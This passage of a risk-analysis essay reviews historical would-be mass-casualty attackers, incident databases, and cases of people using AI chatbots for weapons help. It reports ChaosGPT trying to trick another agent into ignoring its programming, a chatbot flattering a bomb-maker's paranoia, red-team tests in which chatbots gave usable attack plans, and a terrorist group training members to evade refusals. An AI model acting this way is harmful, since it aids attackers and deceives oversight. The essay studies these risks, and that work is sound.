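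According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced to 30 Years for Plot to Kill Muslims*, Crawford asked Jewish organisations in April 2012 to pay for a device to use against "enemies of Israel". He also drove to North Carolina to ask senior Klan members for money. He scouted mosques and an Islamic community centre and school as targets, and considered the White House and the New York governor's mansion. Eric Feight, whom he had met through work, built the remote control.

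Citizens who learned of the plan alerted the authorities. FBI agents posing as businessmen with links to the Klan then gave Crawford a radiation device that they had made safe. Prosecutors charged him and Feight in June 2013. A jury convicted Crawford on all counts in August 2015, making him the first person found guilty under a 2004 law against dirty bombs. The judge sentenced him to thirty years. Feight pleaded guilty to supporting terrorists and received just over eight years.

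Crawford's trial proved that he wanted to kill people, but not that he could have done it. The only radiation device he received came from the FBI, and nobody knows whether he would have found one without the FBI's help. Still, he had chosen his aim and begun looking for money before the agents supplied anything, and he stuck with the plan for more than a year. His persistence suggests that some people with violent grievances have the patience to pursue an unusual weapon.

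Crawford's case also supports the argument that a lone attacker's need for helpers protects the public. He needed money, a machine and someone to build the electronics, and each person he approached could have exposed the plan. With an AI system's help on the electronics, he might not have needed Feight, but he would still have had to ask strangers for money to buy the machine.

### Designing a bomb from public information

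Hahn and Crawford lacked both knowledge and materials, so we can't tell from their failures which shortage mattered more. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory tested knowledge alone by asking physicists to design a nuclear bomb without building it.

France became the fourth country with nuclear weapons in 1960, and American analysts wondered how many more would follow. They called the unknown next one the "Nth country". The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains that the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California wanted to know what a few capable physicists with no nuclear weapons experience could do using only unclassified information.

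The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes declassified government records, has released what is known about the result. In the spring of 1964, the laboratory gave the task to two young physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them the next year, and Pipkorn later left for other work. They could use the laboratory's computers, but had to communicate with its supervising committee in writing so that they could not judge from an expert's expression whether they were on the right track.

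They finished in about three years. Dobson and Selden then travelled around the country briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department and other agencies, without knowing whether the design would work. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them only after their last briefing that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, attracted publicity in 1976 with a term paper on how to design an atomic bomb. He worked from public documents and wanted to show that terrorists could do the same. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper and gave it an A. Newspapers called Phillips the "A-Bomb Kid", and a Pakistani official tried to get a copy.

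Many people concluded from these two cases that secrecy about bomb design no longer offers much protection. The Nth Country Experiment is much stronger evidence for this, because weapons designers with access to secret data assessed the result. Phillips got a good mark from an eminent physicist, but that doesn't prove his bomb would have exploded. His paper does suggest that a student could get further in months than most people would have guessed.

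Neither case means that anyone could do the same. Frank suggested that not every group of three physicists would have succeeded in the experiment. The three who took part were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and the laboratory had selected them for their ability to do independent research. They also had its computers and, unlike the scientists of the Second World War, knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

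A design on paper also leaves out the practical skill needed to make the weapon. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, and that real understanding was much harder to pass on. The Soviet factory that failed to make anthrax from 400 pages of documents had the same difficulty. The experimenters assumed their imaginary country would have explosives plants and workshops, but nobody tested whether the experimenters could have run such facilities.

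### Why fissile material is the obstacle

The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. According to the reports on the experiment, making this material was the main expense of the imaginary country's bomb. They estimated that the facilities would cost 60 million dollars, close to ten times that in today's money, and that running them would take several hundred people and another 10 million dollars a year.

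A small country could pay for this, but a private individual could not, and would find it hard to hide a reactor and several hundred employees. More years of the same work in Hahn's shed or Handl's kitchen would have produced more radioactive waste, but not the material for a bomb.

Private groups would therefore have to get fissile material from a state. States keep it in relatively few places and have strong reasons to guard it, since they might be the target. No private group is known to have obtained enough for a bomb, not even Aum Shinrikyo, which was wealthy and interested in nuclear weapons. Decades after the experiment, Selden nevertheless said that a terrorist group could build a nuclear weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

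It is hard to say how far the lack of fissile material explains why no private group is known to have built a nuclear bomb. Few have seriously tried, and those that did might have failed to construct one even with the material. But the Nth Country Experiment makes it unlikely that ignorance of bomb design is what has stopped them since 1967. An AI system that explained the design perfectly would remove an obstacle that three young physicists overcame with library books and 1960s computers, but it would not supply the material.

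Unlike nuclear weapons, radiological devices need no fissile material. Hospitals and industry use many radioactive sources, and the controls on them have to allow for many legitimate users. A radiological attack is therefore more feasible than a nuclear one, though far less destructive.

### Weapons that need no rare material

The cases of Hahn, Handl and Crawford leave little doubt that some people will begin a dangerous project without the backing of a state or organisation, and two of the three did so only out of curiosity. The cases are a poor guide to how many such people there are. Three of the four cases in this section happened in the United States between 1994 and 2013. If nine more attempts went undiscovered for each of those three, there would have been about thirty in twenty years, or three every two years in a country of nearly 300 million people. Nobody knows the true ratio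 of undiscovered to discovered attempts, and these three are not all the known cases.

Such a count would also include only people who collected materials or looked for a device. Many others may have had the idea and given up because they didn't know how to begin. An AI system that made the first steps easier could lead some of them to try, even if it didn't help with the later steps.

The four were discovered through a report of tyre theft, an email, a homicide and a tip-off. As far as published accounts show, the authorities did not notice any of them by tracking materials. Material controls have therefore worked mainly by keeping fissile material out of reach, and much less by identifying people who collect something weaker. This protects well against a nuclear bomb, which cannot work without fissile material. It protects less well against a weapon made from common ingredients, because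 the authorities would have to notice a suspicious buyer among many innocent ones.

Bostrom's imaginary world of easy nuclear bombs is frightening because scarce materials are no longer an obstacle, and some real weapons lack that obstacle too. Malicious computer code needs no physical ingredients. A biological weapon has to start with a dangerous organism, which may be hard to obtain, but organisms reproduce, so a small sample can be grown into a larger one. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, skill is the main barrier to such a weapon, and we cannot tell from the nuclear record how well that barrier would hold if AI began to supply the skill.

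Recklessness would also be more dangerous with a contagious organism than with radioactive material. Hahn began taking his model apart when a Geiger counter picked up radiation down the street. Someone growing a contagious organism in the same shed might have no warning until a neighbour fell ill, and by then dismantling the equipment would not stop the disease from spreading.

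## People who set out to kill as many as they could

People who want to kill as many people as possible, whoever the victims are, are much rarer than people like Crawford, who wanted to kill Muslims, or Hahn and Handl, who did not want to kill anyone. Writers on the subject keep citing the same few cases, including two students in Chicago, a Japanese cult, an American government scientist and a mathematician in a Montana cabin. Of these, only the students and the cult clearly wanted mass death.

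### R.I.S.E.

In January 1972, Chicago police arrested two city college students, Allan Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18. Prosecutors accused them of planning to put deadly bacteria into the city's water. According to *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978), a report in the Chicago Sun-Times, this was part of a scheme to create a master race by murdering most of humanity. The students called their group R.I.S.E. The journalist Brendan Koerner writes on his blog that Schwandner hoped to recruit eight couples to repopulate the planet.

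Some of the recruits reportedly got scared and informed on the founders. Schwandner and Pera fled to Cuba, where they ended up in prison. Six hijackers whom Cuba expelled in 1978 said Schwandner had died of a beating in 1974. Pera eventually came home and received a light punishment.

W. Seth Carus of the National Defense University wrote the most thorough survey of such cases, *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (1998). He writes that the group was on the verge of releasing several biological agents when the police stepped in. Even with these agents, two teenagers with a little college science almost certainly could not have killed most of humanity. But their intention was as sweeping as any on record, and they had gone well beyond talking about it.

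Like Crawford, they failed because other people knew about the plan. AI labour might not have helped them much with this, since Schwandner seems to have wanted his recruits mainly as parents for a new human race, and an assistant that did all the laboratory work would not have replaced them in that role.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had nearly everything the students lacked. Tucker's *Toxic Terror* (2000), a collection of case studies, describes how the cult used its great wealth to recruit trained chemists from Japanese universities and build a three-storey chemical weapons plant. Even so, Tucker thinks the subway attack probably killed fewer people than an ordinary bomb would have. The cult had made the sarin in haste, its quality was poor and the release method was crude. An earlier sarin attack, in Matsumoto in June 1994,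 had killed eight people.

Its biological work went much worse. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls it the most extensive known biological weapons programme by a private group. Tucker counts ten attempted attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed. The cult's own members were the people most likely to have suffered, as some reportedly caught a disease they were working with.

In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) tried to find out why the cult had more trouble with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Their evidence is unusually good because they interviewed important members of the cult, including some on death row (NTI, *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, gave the general reason when he presented the first edition: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria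 in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). A properly trained chemist could get further by following written instructions. That hands-on feel is the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier, and Aum did not acquire enough of it despite its money.

Ten failures by one team are weaker evidence of difficulty than single failures by ten teams, since the same weakness may have spoiled every attempt, but they are better evidence about persistence. Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter Aum. The cult's leaders kept trying for about five years, which counts against Amodei's critics, who doubt that people who want mass death have the patience for biology.

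The cult also kept its biological weapons programme secret. Carus found no sign that the Japanese authorities knew of its interest in such weapons before the subway attack. American intelligence agencies did not know either, although the cult repeatedly accused the United States of attacking it with chemical and biological weapons. If a wealthy organisation with thousands of members could hide such a programme, one person with a small laboratory might hide one more easily.

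### Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After nearly seven years of investigation, prosecutors were preparing to charge Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent his career on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008. The Department of Justice concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in 2010.

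According to the FBI, Ivins feared his vaccine programme was failing and hoped an attack would revive interest in it. One version of the letter advised the reader to take penicillin, and another announced that it contained anthrax. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would have had no reason to warn them. If the FBI is right, Ivins was a reckless actor who wanted people to notice a danger and accepted that some would die. The death toll stayed low partly because letters reach few people and anthrax does not normally spread from person to person.

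There are serious doubts about whether Ivins sent the anthrax letters. No court heard the evidence. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who was innocent and received a settlement of about $5.8 million. A genetic link between the anthrax in the letters and a flask in Ivins's care was an important part of the case against him, but a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared it without anyone noticing. However, a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who studied his medical records found the circumstantial case persuasive. If the FBI was wrong, someone else with similar skill has escaped detection for about 25 years.

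Bleek writes that the letters and Aum's programme are the only two efforts he knows of by private parties to make and spread an airborne biological weapon or anthrax. Whoever sent the letters had a working weapon but apparently did not want a massacre, unlike Aum, which wanted one but could not make its weapon work.

### Theodore Kaczynski

Kaczynski entered Harvard at sixteen and taught mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, before moving to a cabin in Montana in 1971. Between 1978 and 1995 he planted or mailed sixteen bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. Most targeted individuals, such as scientists and businessmen, but in 1979 he showed that he was willing to kill dozens of strangers at once by getting a bomb into the hold of an airliner, where it filled the cabin with smoke but did not bring the plane down.

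Ted Kaczynski's manifesto, which the Washington Post printed in September 1995, called for a revolution against industrial society. He accepted that many people would die if that society broke down suddenly, since the world could not feed its population without modern technology. This makes him sound like a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. But he had written in a private journal in 1971 that his motive was simply personal revenge and that he did not expect it to accomplish anything. It is hard to say which motive was the real one, or whether he knew himself.

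Kaczynski is not publicly known to have tried to make a weapon on the scale of his stated aim. His training in mathematics gave him no special advantage in making one, and he chose bombs he could build without help. He had no accomplices who could betray him, and he remained free for almost eighteen years. The FBI caught him only after he insisted on publishing his manifesto and his brother recognised the writing.

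Amodei gives Kaczynski, Ivins and Aum as exceptions to the rule that motive and ability seldom go together. They are imperfect exceptions because none clearly had both a wish for mass death and the particular skills needed to cause it.

### What Carus counted

We can't judge how common such people are from four cases that are well known partly because they are strange. Carus tried to list every twentieth-century case in open sources in which someone illicitly used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. He included terrorists, ordinary criminals and government agents acting outside a war, and counted attacks on animals and crops as well as on people. He left out cases that involved only chemicals, and people who passed on their own infections.

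By the February 2001 revision he had researched 269 alleged cases and could confirm 180. They break down as follows.

| Confirmed cases | Terrorists | Criminals | Other or uncertain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired and used an agent | 5 | 16 | 0 | 21 |
| Acquired an agent only | 3 | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| Showed an interest | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Made a threat or hoax | 13 | 29 | 95 | 137 |
| Total | 27 | 56 | 97 | 180 |

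Three quarters of the confirmed cases were threats or hoaxes, and only 33 involved someone who actually had a biological agent. Many of the hoaxes were part of a wave of anthrax scares in the late 1990s. In one, two fourteen-year-olds in Indiana put cinnamon in an envelope because they wanted to see the firemen in their special suits.

Most of those who used a biological agent were criminals targeting a particular victim. Carus could confirm harm to people in only one terrorist case, the 1984 food poisoning in Oregon, which made about 751 people ill and killed nobody. The commune responsible wanted to keep local people from voting in an election. It rejected a more dangerous organism, mainly because a worse outbreak would have attracted attention.

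Carus names only two groups that clearly wanted to kill large numbers of people, R.I.S.E. and Aum. The mass murder row in his table of motives lists four terrorist cases but gives a total of three. Either way, about 2 per cent of the 180 confirmed cases had mass murder as a motive. He could not establish a motive for 88 of the 180, so the true share might be somewhat higher, although most of those 88 were anonymous hoaxes.

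He concludes that the record supports the view that biological agents are difficult to use, but also contains "abundant evidence" that some people have wanted to cause mass casualties with them. He calls bioterrorism a low-probability event with potentially high consequences.

### What POICN counted

A second set of figures comes from START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. Its database, Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors (POICN), covers all CBRN weapons, but only since 1990 and only people with an ideological motive. The magazine War on the Rocks noted that this leaves out criminal and purely personal motives. The database includes attacks, failed attempts, and plots that never led to an attempt.

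Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced the database in *Pick Your POICN*, with 517 events up to 2017. The journal article *Breaking taboos* reports that 224 of them involved the use of a weapon. Breiger (2016) described an earlier edition that had more cases (534) even though it covered fewer years. These counts depend on judgement, and the total presumably fell because researchers removed doubtful cases.

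START's current event database, evidently a continuation of POICN, covers events through 2024. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. More than 80% of the attacks used chemicals. Another 28 were biological, and since 2011 every biological attack has used a toxin, a poison that cannot reproduce or spread from person to person. Over 35 years the attacks killed at least 546 people, an average of fewer than two per attack.

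Binder does not count how many of the attackers wanted mass casualties. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place during an active insurgency, which suggests that many attackers had narrower aims. A rebel who uses a chemical weapon against soldiers may be trying to win a battle. Binder complains that researchers have for decades confused this kind of use with terrorism.

He also describes a separate database of 541 individuals who used or tried to use CBRN weapons between 1932 and 2024, this time including criminals. About a third of them acted alone. Twelve individuals carried out plots that killed at least five people each, 203 in total. All twelve had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. The ideological databases would therefore miss the deadliest lone attackers. But these twelve did not necessarily want to kill as many people as possible. In START's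 smaller database of recent criminal cases, some of the large casualty counts came from ignorance or indifference.

Both Carus and START's POICN database would miss people who wanted mass death but used other weapons. Kaczynski is in neither count because he used ordinary explosives. Of the four cases, only Aum falls within the scope of both. R.I.S.E. came too early for POICN, and the anthrax letters came too late for Carus.

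### Torres's classification of aims

In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2016) asks who would do so if they had the means, whereas the databases sort events by weapon and ideology. Torres complains that researchers on existential risk have paid this question surprisingly little attention. Torres calls dangers that depend on somebody's choices "agential risks", and includes people who would cause a catastrophe, whether by accident or on purpose.

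Torres's earlier work sorted dangerous people by who they are and what moves them, such as religious believers in an apocalypse, radical environmentalists and individuals with private grievances. A later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorts them by what they are trying to bring about. It distinguishes four goals:

- killing a large part of the human population;
- destroying civilisation;
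- setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war;
- causing human extinction.

Torres argues that a person's goal is largely independent of their motive. Two environmentalists might both hate what people have done to the planet, but one might want a smaller population and the other no people at all. R.I.S.E. wanted a smaller population, Kaczynski's manifesto called for an end to industrial society, and Aum's leader had a different goal from either. Ivins, on the FBI's account, had none of these goals.

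None of the four wanted extinction. Schwandner needed survivors to found his new race, and Aum's leader wanted to rule Japan. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that wanted to end human life to end suffering, but in May 2025, after they wrote, a man with similar ideas bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The man, Guy Bartkus, objected to bringing people into existence. The bomb injured several people and killed only him.

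A person's goal affects what he would ask an AI for. Someone who wants survivors has a reason to avoid a weapon that nobody can control, or at least to look for a way to protect his own side. Someone who wants a war may need only to make one government believe that another has attacked it. Only a person who wants extinction has no reason to limit the damage, and he also has the hardest task. A count of people who want "mass death" includes all three groups, so it will overstate the number who would choose the most destructive weapon available.

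### Asking people directly

A few researchers have come close to asking large numbers of people what they wish for, which databases of past acts don't record. In work presented in 2018 on what they call a "need for chaos", the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux surveyed 5,157 people in the United States and 1,336 in Denmark. About 24 per cent agreed that society should be burned to the ground. Another statement on the questionnaire described fantasising about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group could start again, which is very close to what Schwandner planned.

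A quarter of American adults would be more than 60 million people, and nothing in the crime figures suggests that so many are trying to burn down society. The researchers wanted to explain why people share hostile political rumours, which does not depend much on whether anyone means the statement literally. Respondents can agree with it in a second, and doing so commits them to nothing. Many were presumably expressing anger at politicians.

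Some people also answer carelessly or as a joke. In 2013 Public Policy Polling asked 1,247 American voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4 per cent said yes. In a 2022 online survey by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of respondents under thirty claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though the true figure is practically zero.

Errors of this size make surveys almost useless for measuring a very rare wish. Suppose that one person in a million sincerely wants to kill most of humanity and that 4 per cent of respondents would say so without meaning it. For every person who sincerely said yes, about 40,000 others would say it without meaning it. A survey of 1,247 people would contain about fifty false yeses and almost certainly no sincere ones.

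Even if everyone answered honestly, a survey would have to be enormous. By the rule used earlier for quiet years, if all n people surveyed say no, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of the population who would say yes is about 3/n. For 1,247 people, the limit is about 0.24 per cent, or 19 million people worldwide. To show that fewer than one in a million have the wish, a pollster would need about three million people to all say no.

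People who are serious about mass killing have a reason to lie about it. Carus found that people who had biological agents almost never announced it, and that almost all who claimed to have them had none. If people answer pollsters the same way, most of the few who would attempt mass killing will deny it.

### How common the motive might be

The known cases give a rough minimum for the number of such people. R.I.S.E. had two founders. START's database of individuals lists 28 people who operated in Japan, many of them presumably from Aum. That makes about thirty people out of the roughly five billion then alive, or one in 170 million, which would be about fifty people today. Some of Aum's members may only have been obeying orders, which would make the number smaller.

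This minimum leaves out everyone the researchers did not hear about, and there could be many. About 35 per cent of the individuals in START's database operated in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population. Binder thinks the main reason is that American courts are more open than most. If the rest of the world had produced as many recorded cases per person as the United States, the database would contain about 4,500 people instead of 541. Correcting for this alone could raise the count from fifty to about 400.

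Secret attempts add more uncertainty. In Oregon, a state official at first blamed the 1984 outbreak on unhygienic restaurant workers. Investigators found good evidence of a deliberate attack only a year later, when the commune was falling apart. An attempt that failed completely would have left even less evidence, and people who wanted to attack but saw no way to do it would have left no evidence at all.

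Airline pilots are a loose comparison, because a pilot can kill a hundred people or more without further training or equipment. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed airliners in Namibia in 2013 and the French Alps in 2015, and a few other crashes since the early 1990s may have had the same cause. If there were five deliberate crashes in thirty years, and about 200,000 airline pilots were working at any time, the rate was a little under one per million pilots per year. If one person in a million worldwide would do something comparable given equally easy means, that would be about 8,000 people.

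The comparison with pilots could understate or overstate the risk. Airlines screen their pilots, so people in general might be more dangerous. But a suicidal pilot may not want mass death for its own sake, let alone the end of civilisation, and might never take on a project that required months of preparation.

A cautious estimate is therefore that between a few dozen and several thousand people worldwide want mass death strongly enough that they would act on it if they had the means, though the true number could fall outside that range. The number who want human extinction must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The range covers most of the values for the number of willing people in the earlier table, so evidence about motive alone cannot show whether the chance of a catastrophe is small or large.

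Better data could narrow the range. The simplest improvement would be for researchers to review their existing cases and record whether each person wanted mass casualties and, if so, which of Torres's categories applies. Abandoned plots deserve particular attention. Binder knows of 32, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. Interviews with imprisoned plotters could show whether they gave up because they lost interest or because they got stuck, which matters because AI might help someone who is stuck. Binder thinks such interviews would be valuable but warns that they would be expensive and raise difficult ethical questions.

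Researchers could also estimate the number of missing cases by comparing two lists that different people compiled independently. If the first list has 30 names, the second has 20, and 10 appear on both, then the second list contains a third of the names on the first. It has probably captured about a third of all the cases, so there are about 60 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. The method fails for people who leave no trace anywhere, and two lists based on the same newspapers are not independent.

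Police files and news reports generally begin when someone buys something, makes a threat or confides in a person who reports them. A question typed into a chatbot can come much earlier, at a stage when people like Schwandner would once have left no record.

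## What people have asked AI systems to help them build

The best-known request of this kind came in April 2023, when an anonymous user set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity, probably as a joke. ChaosGPT ran on AutoGPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent and was then new and extremely popular.

According to the technology site Futurism, ChaosGPT planned to search Google for the most destructive weapons, write an article about the results, and work out how to fit such weapons into its long-term planning. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a hydrogen bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. The Decoder reports that ChaosGPT then concluded that it needed more power before it could have a bomb like that, and that it should get this power by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. It also started a second AI agent to help with the research,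 but this agent replied that it was only interested in peace. ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to Google, according to Vice, and it achieved nothing else.

This is weak evidence that anyone wants humanity dead. The user could easily have guessed that a program built on 2023 language models would fail, and many people who enjoy giving such an order to a harmless program would not give it to a dangerous one.

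The AutoGPT case is better evidence that someone will give the order. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* notes that this was one of the first things anyone did with AutoGPT, and treats it as a sign that "individual bad actors pose serious risks". The user may not have been a bad actor, but that would matter less with a more capable agent. Someone who falsely tells a pollster that he wants most of humanity to die only spoils the data, but if he jokingly orders a capable and obedient agent to bring that about, it may do so.

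Nobody knows how many people who give an AI agent such an order as a joke would still give it if the agent might succeed. If 10,000 people gave the order to a harmless agent, and one in a hundred of them would repeat it to an agent that had some chance of succeeding, that would mean a hundred dangerous requests from people who don't want to kill anyone. Estimates of how many people want mass death leave out these reckless actors.

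### Plots in Europe and North America

People who planned real attacks have generally asked for help with much smaller weapons. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, which the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism published in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The paper analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots may have helped someone prepare for violence, and excludes the widespread use of AI to make propaganda. It begins with a teenager whom police arrested in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly using AI.

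The eleven plots ICCT counted in nearly two years are few compared with the 58 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks that Europol, the European Union's police agency, counted in the EU in 2024 alone. The two counts use different definitions, and ICCT's is almost certainly too low because it includes only cases where investigators found out about the chatbot and said so publicly. But the comparison suggests that AI had no known part in most recent plots.

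The first widely reported American case came on New Year's Day 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old soldier in the US Army's special forces, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition. Fortune (2025) reports that he also asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In MS NOW's *New Year's incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror*, the local sheriff calls it the first US case he knows of in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

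Livelsberger was not trying to kill as many people as he could. The Media Line's *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT* reports that the police considered the explosion a likely suicide, and that he had called it a "wake-up call" for the country in a note. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said its systems had given him publicly available information and warned against harmful activities. If that is right, ChatGPT may have saved a trained soldier some time but probably did not give him an ability he lacked.

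Guy Bartkus, the Palm Springs clinic bomber, is the plotter whose beliefs come closest to the argument about mass death. Federal investigators said in a court filing that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also charged another man, who shared his views, with sending him materials, which the chatbot could not do.

He objected to all human births, but he bombed one clinic, on a Saturday. He may have wanted to make a point about births and not to commit a massacre, or he may have chosen the worst attack he thought he could manage. His case shows that a person with an extreme wish about humanity as a whole will ask an AI for help, even if only with a fairly ordinary bomb.

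Prosecutors accused Michael Gann, a 55-year-old man from Long Island, of building seven bombs with AI's help, according to NBC News' *Helped by AI, man built bombs he planned to detonate in Manhattan* (2025). He allegedly called the process "easier than buying gun powder". This is more direct evidence of uplift than anything the police have released about Livelsberger. But it is one man's opinion, which prosecutors had good reason to quote, and people built homemade bombs long before chatbots.

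### A chatbot called Prometheus

In the case of Ben Banham, a 38-year-old supermarket manager in Essex, the chatbot's encouragement may have mattered more than its technical help. Banham was a "prepper" who stockpiled food in case of war or disaster. In March 2026 police searched his flat, found a homemade explosive device and evacuated 80 properties while the army made it safe. At his trial that September he admitted possessing the device but denied intending to hurt anyone or damage anything.

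Columbia Gorge News reported that jurors at the hearing read Banham's conversations with ChatGPT. He had named the chatbot Prometheus, after the figure in Greek myth who gave people fire, because it gave him knowledge. When he said some people thought he was paranoid, it replied that he was "paying attention in a world addicted to denial". It also told him he had the right mindset. The prosecutor said Banham had accepted this encouragement while ignoring words of caution from people close to him. In diary entries that began in July 2025, Banham wrote about "Project Prometheus", a plan to make explosives to defend the family home, and about designing a device that could injure or kill as a last resort.

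Nothing in the report suggests that Banham asked about nuclear or other CBRN weapons. If his account of his intentions is true, he was a reckless actor who kept a bomb in a family flat, much as David Hahn kept radioactive material in a shed. Hahn's family failed to stop him because they did not understand what he was doing. People around Banham were worried, but a chatbot told him he was right.

Most discussion of AI and weapons is about whether AI makes a willing person more likely to succeed. Banham's case raises the possibility that AI also makes more people willing, by agreeing with people whose friends and relatives would have talked them out of it. One trial cannot establish this, because nobody knows what he would have done without the chatbot. But if AI does have this effect, the number of willing people could grow even without any technical help from models.

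### Terrorist groups

The count of plots is higher worldwide. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist content, identified 30 cases in which AI assisted plotters, which together killed more than 70 people. The deadliest case that The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes is a car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. A member of the al-Qaeda-linked cell behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The cell might well have built the bomb from the videos alone, so the deaths don't measure what AI added.

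Almost all these cases came to light because an attack took place or the police prevented one. NDTV's *How Terrorist Groups Are Using AI To Plan Attacks And Make Bombs* reports that a researcher named Juelich took a different approach, holding nearly 60 interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Several said members had used chatbots to get technical information about weapons and attacks, and a former commander told her, "We used it a lot." The group held training sessions, reportedly led by people with links to Islamic State, on how to get useful answers and avoid refusals.

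This suggests that the published cases are only a small share of the actual ones. Former fighters may exaggerate, and 27 people who left one group don't represent all terrorists, but they had no obvious reason to invent training courses. Their accounts also suggest that fear of being watched won't reliably keep dangerous people away from chatbots, since the group taught its members how to hide.

They wanted the chatbots to help with explosives, improve the weapons they already had, and suggest new attacks. An insurgent army fighting for territory has little use for a contagious disease, so the interviews are better evidence of whether violent people will ask AI for help than of whether they will ask for the most destructive weapon it can help them build.

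### Testers who pretended to be attackers

Researchers and officials have also posed as attackers to see how chatbots respond. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and CNN published a test of ten chatbots in which researchers pretended to be 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. According to *Μελέτη* ("Study"), from the Greek station BEST TV, eight of the ten were willing to help choose targets and weapons. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half of the requests. Meta said it had fixed the problem. Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model, and said its current one gave no usable information beyond what anyone could find in a library or online.

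The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, went further and tried to obtain complete plans. In the spring of 2026 its staff tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. They asked two of the four about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two about an attack on the electrical grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than twelve hours. Outside experts judged that the bombs would explode and the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

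Anthropic pointed out that the GAO had not checked how far the same people would have got without AI, so the test could not measure uplift. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators put the plans together partly from outside sources and their own experience, and that OpenAI asked where the details had come from. The GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies. All four companies said that their products had improved since. OpenAI retried the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and said the model refused those that had led to three unacceptable answers.

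These are fair objections to any claim about how much AI helped, but they matter less to the narrower point that refusals do not necessarily end the conversation. The GAO's staff kept going because it was their job, and someone who had been angry for years might be just as persistent.

Neither test was about CBRN weapons, but Tech Against Terrorism included them in the second edition of its own benchmark, published in October 2026. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the organisation put 627 questions to 162 models. It ranked 134 of the models, and only two, both from Anthropic, passed. Another 41 gave at least four answers that a terrorist could have used without changes, on subjects from attack planning to CBRN weapons. 24 models answered in full even when a user said he was a terrorist who intended mass harm.

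The worst results came from open-weight models whose safeguards someone had removed. One of these models answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. The man who had modified it, a self-described National Socialist, was selling access for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi slogans. He evidently thought some people would pay for a chatbot that answered such questions, though a single seller does not prove that there are many buyers.

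### What AI companies see and whom they tell

The companies that run chatbots have far better evidence than any outsider about what people ask for, because they have records of the conversations. None of the large developers appears to publish regular figures on how many users seek help with CBRN weapons, although they can produce such figures when they choose to. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning.

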